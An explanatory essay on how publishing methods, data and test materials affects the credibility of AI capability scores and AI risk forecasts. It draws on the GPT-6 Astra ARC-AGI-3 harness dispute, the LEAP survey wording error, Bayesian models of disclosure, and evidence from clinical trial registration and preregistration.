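# How Publishing Methods Affects the Credibility of AI Risk Forecasts and Capability Claims

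## What counts as methodological detail, and whose trust is at stake

Methodological detail is whatever a publisher reveals about how it produced a claim, including the procedure, assumptions, parameters, data, code, and test questions. Some people who forecast AI risks or measure AI capabilities publish a number and little else, while others include some or all of these details. Outsiders use them to find omissions and manipulation. Opponents also use them to discredit claims whose makers could have avoided this by staying vague. Whether publishing more makes people believe a claim is a separate question from whether it should.

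### One score and one forecast

OpenAI reported in its launch post *GPT-6 Astra* (3 September 2026) that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and it called the test saturated. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules a player must work out without instructions. A reader who sees only the headline would conclude that an AI system now plays these games about as well as anyone could.

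The ARC Prize Foundation, which built the test, published its method the same day. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives results from two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that sets what tools it can use and what it remembers between steps. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% in the adapter harness. The foundation added that it was not claiming Astra to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn whatever people can learn, just as efficiently.

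ARC-AGI-3 is a capability evaluation, a test of what an AI system can do. Developers and governments often use such tests to judge how dangerous a system is. The choice of harness is part of elicitation, which means the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. Someone comparing companies needs the 62.7% figure. The 99.9% figure is probably more relevant to someone worried about what a determined user could get out of Astra, since any developer can call the features that the adapter uses. ARC Prize also set a human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking, for each level, the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, but that figure comes from an adapter run, and the median for each level leaves out the people who failed it.

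The forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In a report of late 2025, the institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick "rapid progress" as the best match for what had happened. The pseudonymous writer titotal explained why the two differ in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 20% to vote that way if it doesn't (the figures adapt titotal's). Her best forecast of the vote is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Reporting that answer as her probability of rapid progress would overstate it by 13 points. Her best answer also depends on the scoring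 rule. It is 36% because LEAP scores this question by squared error, which rewards an answer at the average, but it would be 20% under absolute error.

Few panellists will have done this sum in the middle of a long survey. At least one, a forecaster with a strong record, admitted answering the simpler question by mistake, so it is unclear what the 23% measures. The institute now writes instead that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario.

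### Five levels of detail

| Level | What the publisher releases | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Headline result | "99.9% on ARC-AGI-3"; "a 23% chance of rapid progress" | Judge whether the claim is plausible, given what they already know |
| Verbal description | Which harness; who answered; what "AGI" means | Spot a missing case or an unfair comparison |
| Parameters and assumptions | Reasoning effort, number of test items, scoring rule | Work out how uncertain the result is and how far it hangs on one choice |
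| Data and code | Single runs or answers, analysis scripts | Re-run the analysis, and change it |
| Full test materials | The games; the survey question as panellists saw it | Repeat the test, and judge whether it measures what the publisher claims |

A sentence or two about the method is often enough to expose a bad comparison. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the technology news site TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large gain.

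Forecasts also benefit from this kind of reading. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panellists will agree AGI exists, and named 2050 as the median year if that happens. A headline could shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", but an expert who gave both answers puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at only about 40%. The definition is also demanding. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the same post defines the AGI question differently, by reference to the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, and a careful reader can catch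 that discrepancy without any data.

When run parameters are published, outsiders can test their suspicions about a score. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the live post gave 99.99%. The change could look like inflation for publicity, but ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% as the adapter score at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% as the score at a lower setting. OpenAI's post said its scores were the maximum at any effort, so the company had probably replaced one run's score with the best run's. The table does not show the second decimal place in 99.99%.

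Nobody can do this when parameters are missing. Forlini also found that Astra's hallucination rate, the share of answers in which the model makes things up, was 4.2% in early versions of the post, then 2%, then 4.2% again. Readers would look for an explanation in the model report, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests (OpenAI calls its own a system card), but Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that this one did not even give the number of test items. If the items are independent, the standard error of a 4.2% rate is about 2 percentage points on 100 items and 0.2 points on 10,000, so a drop to 2% could be chance on the smaller test but is very unlikely to be chance on the larger one. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, gives a similar example in which a score of 83% on 100 questions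 has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87% may not be better.

Settings can matter more than sampling noise. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes Sol's poor score to the official harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol reached 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction switched on, compared with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. If the settings tripled Sol's score, it started at about 13%, but ARC Prize's Standard figure for Sol is 7.8%. OpenAI may have used a different set of games, in which case the comparison with Opus 5 also needs a caveat.

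Most published results omit some of the information needed to re-run the evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 100,000 results from leaderboards, papers and developers, and checked for the few settings a re-run requires, such as the output length limit and the temperature (how random the model's output is). At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. When a developer and an outside party both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside parties filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average and the developers filled in none. Some of the missing values may be in documents that the researchers' software did not collect, so the figure describes the usable public record and is weaker evidence of deliberate withholding.

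Published data and code let outsiders recompute a result as well as check it. Critics of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task an AI model can complete, used data that METR had published, and critics of the AI 2027 timelines forecast used its published code. Full test materials also let outsiders question the test itself. The LEAP error came to light because the institute had printed the full three-and-a-half-page question in its report. The body text described a probability of rapid progress, a footnote described the probability that panellists would choose "rapid", and the printed question asked for a percentage of panellists. Even a publisher that releases all its materials can mislead people who read only the headline.

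Evaluators have good reasons not to publish all their materials. Public test questions tend to end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have already seen them, and some questions would help people build weapons. ISED therefore advises evaluators to be as open as they can by default, and to share sensitive material only with governments, designated evaluators or the developer concerned.

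### Perceived and warranted credibility

Perceived credibility is how far an audience believes a claim or its source, while warranted credibility is how far the evidence justifies believing the claim. An experimenter can measure perceived credibility by asking readers what they believe, but assessing warranted credibility requires judging the evidence.

A single disclosure can make a report more reliable while lowering readers' trust in it. The LEAP correction made the report more accurate, which is a reason to rely more on the corrected passage. But the discussion had turned to one faulty question out of 18, and Yarrow Bouchard, who first caught the mistake, regretted that this tends to happen to large pieces of work that are mostly right. Readers who followed the argument may well have trusted the whole report less. That would not be entirely unreasonable, since titotal had not checked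 the other questions in the same detail and noticed two more that ask for a percentage of the panel, though both seemed less confusing.

If a developer admits that it ran a safety test on only 20 items, readers have reason to put less weight on the result, but some will trust the developer more for admitting it.

### Three audiences

Specialists do the checking, but they are few, and each can check only a narrow range of things. A reader can be a specialist on some parts of a model report and a layperson on others. A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, goes through OpenAI's system card at length, but its author concedes having neither the time nor the expertise to judge the choice of biology tests.

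The claims that journalists, officials and other intermediaries pass on depend on how much they read. On the day TNW gave its readers the 99.9% figure alone, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026), a trade magazine article, put the lower figure first in its headline. Both outlets could read the same table, which ARC Prize had published. Some intermediaries have an interest in the claims they pass on. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, by Good Judgment, a forecasting firm with a commercial stake in human forecasters, uses the Forecasting Research Institute's full report to dispute the institute's own blog summary of it. The firm's motive is a reason for care, but anyone can compare the report with the summary.

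Technical evaluators and policy staff want different things from the same evaluation report. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who produce or use evaluations (10 according to the abstract). Nearly all the technical evaluators worried about whether they could re-run a result, while every policy participant wanted a clear takeaway because policy staff have little time. The team therefore built two views of the same records. A researcher sees a list of the missing settings, while an official sees the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) found the same tension in a review of 68 papers, since nobody can verify a result without the method, but too much technical terminology shuts out non-experts.

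The public sees little of this and mostly learns what the checkers concluded, if those conclusions reach as many people as the claim did. The comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% had already spread widely by the time TNW published its correction.

### Three rival claims about what detail does

One argument for openness is that a publisher can easily make a bare number look better. It can report the best of several runs, compare itself with a rival tested under worse conditions, or drop a test that went badly, and readers can't see any of this in a headline figure. Once the method is public, other people can detect these practices, publishers who expect to be caught have less reason to try them, and a claim that survives hostile reading deserves some belief. Openness also protects honest publishers. Forlini found the changes to OpenAI's post by comparing archived copies of the page. OpenAI said it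 had been fixing the numbers to reflect its best estimate, and two of the edits raised the scores of Anthropic's models. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, thought such late changes were ordinary, but wanted companies to report what had changed in the test whenever they revise a figure. If OpenAI had done so, readers could have checked its explanation. Because it didn't, Reuel and Hardy could reasonably raise the possibility of "benchmaxxing", the practice of re-running tests under new conditions until the score improves.

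One objection to publishing detailed methods is that they give critics something to attack, while vaguer rivals escape. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute told titotal that he was frustrated with the critiques on the forum, because the report had five main findings and each rested on several pieces of evidence. The passage with the faulty sentence had contrasted the panel with the leaders of AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. A company leader who names a year in an interview gives critics no question wording, scoring rule or footnote to fault. Over time, critics will find more errors in the careful forecaster's work, and an audience that counts errors will wrongly trust the vague forecaster more. This argument assumes that readers do not treat a missing method as a bad sign.

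Both of these arguments assume that somebody reads the detail. Most people may not, and a long appendix, an equation or a table of settings may persuade them just by being there. If so, a publisher could make a report more convincing by making it longer, and filler would work as well as code. Readers could then infer little from the length of a model report about whether any particular test in it was sound. The hallucination test in Astra's system card is a small example of this risk. An experimenter could test this by giving readers two equally long and technical reports, one sound and one with a serious flaw in its method, and seeing whether they believe the sound one more.

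## What publishing a method should do to a reader's belief

Publishing a method can change what a reasonable reader believes in three ways. Critics may find a flaw, or look for one and fail (detection). People with sound methods may be more willing to publish them than people with unsound ones, which makes the choice to publish evidence of soundness (selection). People who expect critics may work more carefully (deterrence). Probability theory shows how large each effect should be, and laboratory games show where real readers' beliefs differ from what the theory prescribes.

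### Detection

A reader can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much scrutiny of a claim should change their belief in it. In an example with illustrative numbers, a forecaster publishes a claim with its full method, and a reader thinks the claim is sound with probability 0.6. Critics find a serious flaw in 50% of unsound claims and wrongly allege one in 10% of sound claims.

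Among 1,000 such claims, 600 are sound and 400 are unsound. Critics allege a flaw in 60 of the sound claims and 200 of the unsound ones, so a claim they object to is sound with probability 60/260, or about 0.23. Of the 740 claims they don't object to, 540 are sound, so a reader's belief in one of those should rise from 0.6 to about 0.73.

The reader's average belief stays at 0.6, since 0.26 × 0.23 + 0.74 × 0.73 = 0.6. This holds whatever the numbers are, because a reader who could predict that scrutiny would raise her belief should have raised it already. But scrutiny makes her beliefs more accurate on average. A common measure of error is the Brier score, the average squared gap between a probability and the truth (1 for sound, 0 for unsound). Scrutiny lowers it here from 0.24 to 0.19.

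A publisher can still reasonably expect scrutiny to help her. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, showed that, roughly, when two people start from different beliefs, each expects a more informative test to bring the other's belief closer to their own. A forecaster who is 90% sure of her claim thinks there is a 14% chance that critics will object, so she expects the reader's belief to rise from 60% to 66% on average. A sceptic who gives the claim 20% expects the same scrutiny to lower the reader's belief to 52% on average, so both would welcome it.

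If critics allege flaws in sound claims almost as often as in unsound ones, their objections carry almost no information. Suppose they wrongly allege a flaw in 45% of sound claims and correctly find one in 50% of unsound claims. A reader's belief that a claim is sound is then about 0.57 after an allegation and 0.62 without one, and the Brier score barely moves from 0.24, even though the critics catch as many real flaws as before.

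Even honest critics can be unreliable. *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* (McElreath and Smaldino, 2015) presents a mathematical model of research in which repeating studies gradually separates true hypotheses from false ones. But whatever makes the first findings unreliable also affects the repetitions. Someone who re-runs an AI forecast with different assumptions has to make many of the same uncertain choices as the forecaster, and can get them wrong just as easily.

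All of this assumes that the reader knows how reliable the critics are. If their false-allegation rate is 45% and she thinks it is 10%, her belief drops to 0.23 after an allegation, when the evidence justifies 0.57. Averaged over cases with and without an allegation, her belief falls from 0.6 to about 0.5, although the critics have told her almost nothing. So publishing a method can lower average perceived credibility, though it can't lower average warranted credibility. The reader can also become too confident. If nobody has read the method and she treats the lack of allegations as evidence that it is sound, her belief rises to 0.73 when it should stay at 0.6.

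### Selection

Now suppose that forecasters can choose whether to publish their methods, and that 80% of those with sound claims do so, compared with 40% of those with unsound claims. Of the 1,000 claims, 480 sound and 160 unsound ones come with a method, so publication alone raises the reader's belief that a claim is sound from 0.60 to 0.75. The claims without a method include 120 sound and 240 unsound ones, so belief in one of these falls to 0.33. The reader can make both adjustments without reading the method.

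If the more careful critics then examine the published claims, belief rises to 0.84 when they allege no flaw and falls to 0.38 when they do. Even a published claim with a serious alleged flaw is slightly more credible than one whose method stays secret. The 0.84 is probably too high, because it is based on the assumption that critics catch half of the unsound published claims. Claimants who know about a glaring flaw are more likely to keep their method secret, so the flaws in published methods will tend to be harder to see. If critics caught only a quarter, belief would be about 0.78 in a claim they didn't object to and about 0.55 in one they did, since a larger share of their objections would be mistaken.

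The increase in belief from publishing comes entirely from sound claimants publishing twice as often as unsound ones. If unsound claimants can write a long appendix as easily as sound ones, both will do so equally often, and belief should stay at 0.6. Code that anyone can run is better evidence, because a claimant with something to hide has more reason to withhold it.

Silence about a method should count for less when few claimants publish their methods. Suppose only 10% of sound claimants and 5% of unsound ones publish. Publishing still raises a reader's belief from 0.60 to 0.75, but silence now lowers it only to 0.59, because nearly all claimants of both kinds are silent. Many AI developers leave details out of their reports, so a reader may be right not to mark down any one of them for it.

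Economists call the argument that this kind of general silence can't last "unravelling". Its classic sources are Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*. Suppose five evaluators have methods that range in quality from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and readers know this but can't see an evaluator's quality unless she publishes. If nobody publishes, readers assume the average, which is 3, so the evaluators at 4 and 5 gain by publishing. Those still silent now average 2, so the evaluator at 3 publishes too. The last two average 1.5, so the evaluator at 2 publishes, and readers can infer that the one still silent is at 1. In Milgrom's version, buyers expect any product information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

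Unravelling needs conditions that AI forecasting and testing often fail to meet:

- **The publisher can prove what is true.** *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a common theme in this literature: unravelling fails when the audience doesn't know how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that she has no more. An AI evaluator who publishes three test runs and can't show that there was no fourth is in a similar position.
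- **Publishing is cheap enough.** *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) lists cost among the standard reasons for unravelling to fail, but *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that a small cost isn't enough. Some senders must do worse by publishing than they would if the audience assumed the worst about them. In the example, a cost worth 0.3 points of quality changes nothing. At a cost of 1.5 the evaluator at 2 would be left with 0.5, so she prefers to stay silent and pass for a 1.
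- **The audience has no other reason to think well of the silent.** Harbaugh and To (2005) found that a sender whom people already expect to be good can withhold good news, and that the weakest sender with good news has the most to gain from announcing it, so that announcing it can look bad. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018), a Columbia Law School site, cites studies in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings.

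### Whether readers distrust silence

Unravelling also needs readers who treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it, and a receiver then acted on what she had or hadn't learned. The experimenters also asked both players what they believed, which let them separate a receiver's mistaken belief from a careless choice.

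Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were accurate. Receivers also acted on their beliefs, but many were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been shown. Senders therefore knowingly benefited from withholding information.

The example of the five evaluators shows how this stops the unravelling partway. Suppose readers assume that a silent evaluator has a quality of 2.2. The evaluators with qualities of 1 and 2 then prefer staying silent to publishing. Their average quality is 1.5, so readers overrate silent evaluators by 0.7 on average.

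Jin and colleagues limit their finding to receivers who lack repeated feedback. This matters for AI forecasts, because someone who trusts an unexplained prediction about 2030 won't learn for years whether that was a mistake. Capability claims get tested sooner, so readers have more chance to learn whose unexplained claims to distrust.

A publisher can also reveal some things and leave out others. In the experiment *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders with two attributes to report revealed more bad news than senders with one, because they expected receivers to be suspicious of a gap. Receivers did not become more suspicious, so a developer that describes its harness but omits the number of runs may raise less suspicion than it expects.

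Selective reporting may do more damage than silence. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) gave senders 1, 3, 10 or 50 pieces of evidence and let them show at most one or at most three. Senders earned more when receivers guessed higher, and receivers earned more when they guessed closer to the truth. Senders with plenty of evidence rarely hid anything outright and mostly showed their best pieces. Receivers became more sceptical as the pool grew, but still guessed too high. Their errors were about as large for cherry-picked evidence as for concealed evidence, and cherry-picking was far more common.

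A published pass should raise a reader's belief less when the publisher ran more tests and chose which to show. Suppose a sound claim passes any one test with probability 0.6 and an unsound claim with probability 0.3. One pass from a single test raises belief from 0.6 to 0.75. If the publisher ran ten tests and published only one pass, belief should rise to just 0.61, because an unsound claim would also pass at least one of the ten about 97% of the time. Farina's receivers knew how much evidence the sender had, but readers of a model report often don't, so they may make larger errors. A rule requiring developers to publish three results would help little if they could choose the three from fifty.

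### Competing with a silent rival

People who publish their methods often compete for attention with people who don't, such as a company leader who names a year for AGI in an interview. The table combines the earlier numbers. In each row, 80% of sound claimants and 40% of unsound ones publish their methods, and critics find a flaw in half of the unsound claims they examine.

| Critics and reader | Belief in the silent rival | Published, no flaw alleged | Published, flaw alleged |
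|---|---|---|---|
| 10% false allegations; the reader draws the right inferences | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| 45% false allegations; the reader draws the right inferences | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 45% false allegations; the reader assumes 10% and ignores the choice to publish | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.23 |

A reader who draws the right inferences always trusts a claimant who publishes her method more than one who doesn't, whatever critics allege. The reader in the bottom row gives a sound claimant an average credence of 0.51 if she publishes and 0.60 if she doesn't, so an honest forecaster who cares only about being believed would not publish her method. This reader forgives silence and overrates objections, two separate mistakes that both favor the claimant who doesn't publish.

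Competition does not reliably correct the first mistake. *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition* (Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, 2025) found that competition in a laboratory market made sellers disclose more but also made buyers more naive, which offset the benefit of the extra disclosure. Describing the situation as competitive was enough to change buyers' behavior. AI companies visibly compete, so their readers may become less skeptical too, though the experiment did not involve technical claims.

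Expert reviewers can make the problem worse. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a preprint about false positives in research done with generative AI, argues that an author who reports how many analyses she tried may fare worse in review than a competitor who doesn't. The preprint doesn't measure how often this happens, but the incentive to stay silent is plausible, since reviewers can object only to analyses they know about. It calls for journals to stop penalizing such disclosure.

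### Deterrence

Nosek and colleagues (2012), in *Scientific Utopia*, argue that publicly documenting how a laboratory works makes bad practices easier to detect and could also make them rarer. If bad practices do become rarer, readers' belief should rise on average, which detection alone cannot achieve. If, for example, the expectation of scrutiny raises the share of sound claims from 60% to 75%, a reader who knows this should start with 75% confidence in each claim, even if no critic ever examines it.

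Publishing a method deters shortcuts only if the people making the claim expect the scrutiny while they are still working. A forecaster who decides whether to publish after seeing how the work went can take a shortcut and then withhold the method. The deterrent is stronger when she commits in advance, as drug companies do when they register a trial.

Careless critics weaken deterrence as well as detection. Suppose an allegation does some amount of damage to a claimant's reputation, and a shortcut turns a sound claim into an unsound one. If careful critics accuse 10% of sound claims and 50% of unsound ones, the shortcut raises her chance of facing an allegation by 40 percentage points. If careless critics accuse 45% of sound claims and 50% of unsound ones, it raises her chance by only 5 points. The damage from an allegation would then have to be eight times as large to deter the same shortcut,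 and honest claimants would suffer it almost as often as dishonest ones, so many of them would rather not publish.

Penalties may also fail because laboratories that publish more positive findings can outcompete more diligent ones. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, note that in some models bad science persists even when failed replications bring a penalty. In their own model, laboratories can also spend effort on theory, which lets them test hypotheses that are more likely to be true. Theory restored careful work and minimized false positives, even without replication. In the example, theory raises the 0.6 that the reader starts from.

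Readers' suspicion can change how much research people do as well as how carefully they do it. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes a model by Henry (2009) in which a researcher chooses how much costly research to do. When the audience can't see how much she did, she may do extra to counter the suspicion that she is showing only good results. An AI developer in that position might run more tests than the question needs, when a credible list of every test it ran could have reassured readers at lower cost.

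## Whether open methods expose errors and selective reporting in science and polling

Medical researchers already publish something close to a credible list of every test. Before a clinical trial starts, they enter its outcomes (what they will measure to judge the treatment) in a public register that dates each entry. They name one or two primary outcomes, which determine the trial's main conclusion, and usually several secondary ones. When the results appear in a journal, anyone can compare the article with the register entry and see whether the researchers dropped an outcome, added one, or promoted a secondary outcome that came out well to primary.

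By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures 12 independent outcomes. At least one will show a significant benefit in about 26% of such trials, so if researchers can choose the main outcome afterwards, about a quarter of useless drugs will look effective. The true share is probably lower because real outcomes tend to be correlated. Registering the main outcome before the trial prevents researchers from choosing it after they see the results.

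### One trial, outcome by outcome

The COMPare project, led from Oxford University, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*). For each trial, a researcher looked for a protocol (a detailed plan) dated before the trial began or, failing that, the registry entry as it stood at the time. The researcher listed every outcome in it, read the paper and its appendices in full, and marked each outcome as reported, reported under the wrong heading, or missing. Outcomes that appeared only in the paper went on a separate list. A second researcher and then a senior clinician checked the work.

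COMPare judged the papers by CONSORT, reporting guidelines that all five journals were listed as endorsing. CONSORT lets researchers change their outcomes as long as they say so in the paper, so COMPare counted a declared change as correct reporting.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) published one of the trials, which tested the hepatitis C treatment sofosbuvir-velpatasvir. One of its two planned primary outcomes was how many patients stopped treatment because of side effects. The researchers reported this figure, 1 of 624, but demoted it to a secondary outcome. The plan also included patients' response four weeks after treatment ended. NEJM's editors cited a "week 4" figure in the paper as proof that COMPare was wrong to call this outcome missing, but that figure came from the fourth week of the 12-week treatment.

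The plan also called for reporting the share of patients with almost no detectable virus at up to 8 weeks, but the paper reported it only for weeks 2 and 4. The paper gave the average amount of virus at the start but no later average, so its other figures didn't convey the change since the start, although the editors argued that they did.

This doesn't suggest that the drug failed, and one patient in 624 stopping treatment is a good result however the outcome is classified. A register can show that researchers departed from their plan, but not why. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review in which eight studies had examined which outcomes the switching favoured. It favoured statistically significant outcomes in half of the trials. The reviewers thought this was an underestimate, because they often couldn't see everything that the researchers had measured.

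### How journals and researchers answered

COMPare found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials (87%) and sent the journals a correction letter for each of those trials. Across all 67, researchers had correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and had added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying so.

| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
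|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| NEJM | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

NEJM papers were the best at reporting primary outcomes, but they reported only 47% of secondary outcomes, and the journal rejected all 20 letters. Readers who judged journals by their published corrections would have thought NEJM and JAMA had nothing to correct. *The Lancet* published most of the letters it received, but took 150 days on average.

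NEJM's editors said any interested reader could compare the paper with the registered plan. COMPare took between one and seven hours per trial to make that comparison, and only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. NEJM and JAMA both said they lacked space to report every planned outcome, although their papers included unplanned ones. JAMA's editors also described errors in registry entries as a matter for the people who run the registries.

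In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the researchers' replies. Twenty teams answered the 23 published letters, and nearly all their replies contained statements that COMPare judged inaccurate or problematic. One team wrote that its paper had said the missing outcomes would appear in a later publication, but COMPare could find no such statement. Others stressed how hard trials are to run, or argued that readers should trust them because they had not meant to manipulate anything.

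COMPare's verdicts need some care because it was grading replies to its own letters. In one BMJ trial, the researchers had measured depression and anxiety at several points over two years, and COMPare counted each time point as a separate outcome, producing 21 undeclared outcomes. The researchers thought this exaggerated the problem. CONSORT supports COMPare's way of counting, but a reader who saw only the number 21 would probably imagine something worse than a full table of follow-up results.

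COMPare also published its own coding sheets, and feedback on them revealed two mistakes among 756 alleged discrepancies (0.26%). Other mistakes may have gone unnoticed. Still, an allegation from COMPare was very strong evidence that a paper departed from its plan, and much weaker evidence that its conclusion was wrong.

### Registration and the fall in positive results

A register may also deter researchers from switching outcomes, which should make positive results rarer even if nobody checks. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.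 Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

The best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure that researchers had not declared as primary. If researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, they could have reported success in about half of the later trials, close to the old rate.

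Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the fall. The later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since 64% of them used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Drug companies' involvement and a habit of leaving failed trials unpublished should both have pushed results upwards. They thought a shortage of good new drugs was unlikely, because regulators had already approved the treatments. They took more seriously the improvement in ordinary care for heart patients, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute's greater involvement in designing and running its trials. Because registration arrived at the same time as other changes around 2000, they did not claim that it caused the fall.

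Their tables give two more reasons for caution. Researchers can't easily redefine death from any cause after the fact, yet benefits on that measure also became rarer, falling from 5 of the 24 trials that reported it to at most 1 of 25. With numbers this small, the drop could be chance, but something besides outcome switching may have changed. Also, 12 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the ClinicalTrials.gov register. Those researchers must have registered partway through, which is a weaker safeguard than registering before the first patient enrols.

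Very large trials often find no benefit. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 mega-trials (28%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Compared with that rate, the institute's early rate of 57% looks too high and its later rate of 8% looks rather low, so registration probably explains only part of the fall. Registration also did not end selective reporting. In 19% of COMPare's trials, the researchers left out at least one planned primary outcome.

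### Plans that don't bind

Psychologists later took up the idea as preregistration, which means publicly recording hypotheses and an analysis plan before seeing the results. They had good reason to, since a 2015 project that repeated a set of psychology studies got significant results in only 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the original studies (*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, 2026). OSF Registries now holds more than 100,000 public registrations. The same paper argues for preregistering experiments on AI agents, where a researcher can easily try another prompt and run everything again.

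If preregistration stops researchers from hunting for significant results, preregistered studies should report fewer of them. Three earlier comparisons found this, and the largest gap was 44% positive results against 96%. However, all three included registered reports, which reviewers assess before the researchers collect any data. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) excluded registered reports and compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 others on similar topics from the same years. The preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors. They did have larger samples, and their researchers more often calculated in advance how large a sample they needed.

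The preregistered studies' larger samples complicate the comparison. A larger study is more likely to detect a real effect, so the preregistered studies could have produced fewer false positives and more true ones, leaving the total about the same. The researchers also counted results differently in the two groups, because only the preregistered studies had a written plan to match results against. The study is decent evidence that a preregistration label reveals little about a paper, and weaker evidence that writing a plan is useless.

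Results from other fields are mixed. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* examined 515 studies linking brain measurements to psychological traits and found significant results in 81% of the preregistered ones and 97% of the rest, but only 26 were preregistered. In sports science, *The Uptake of Preregistration* found a difference too small to matter between preregistered and other studies. Over two-thirds of the preregistered studies reported a hypothesis that was missing from their plan, which outsiders could see only because the plans were public.

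In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) argue that a vague plan, or one that researchers depart from without good reason, protects readers little better than no plan. Citing van den Akker and colleagues, they add that preregistration doesn't necessarily predict whether a finding will replicate. But van den Akker's team compared features that often go with unreliable findings and did not repeat any experiments, so they did not directly test whether preregistered findings replicate more often.

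### Experiments that nobody could repeat from the paper

Like a registered plan, a published method helps only if it is detailed enough. Between 2013 and 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team could not write a complete protocol for any of the experiments from the paper alone. For 17 experiments, the team needed only a few clarifications from the original authors, such as catalogue numbers for materials. For 10, it needed extensive clarification, including how many cells to inject into each mouse and on which day to take the measurements.

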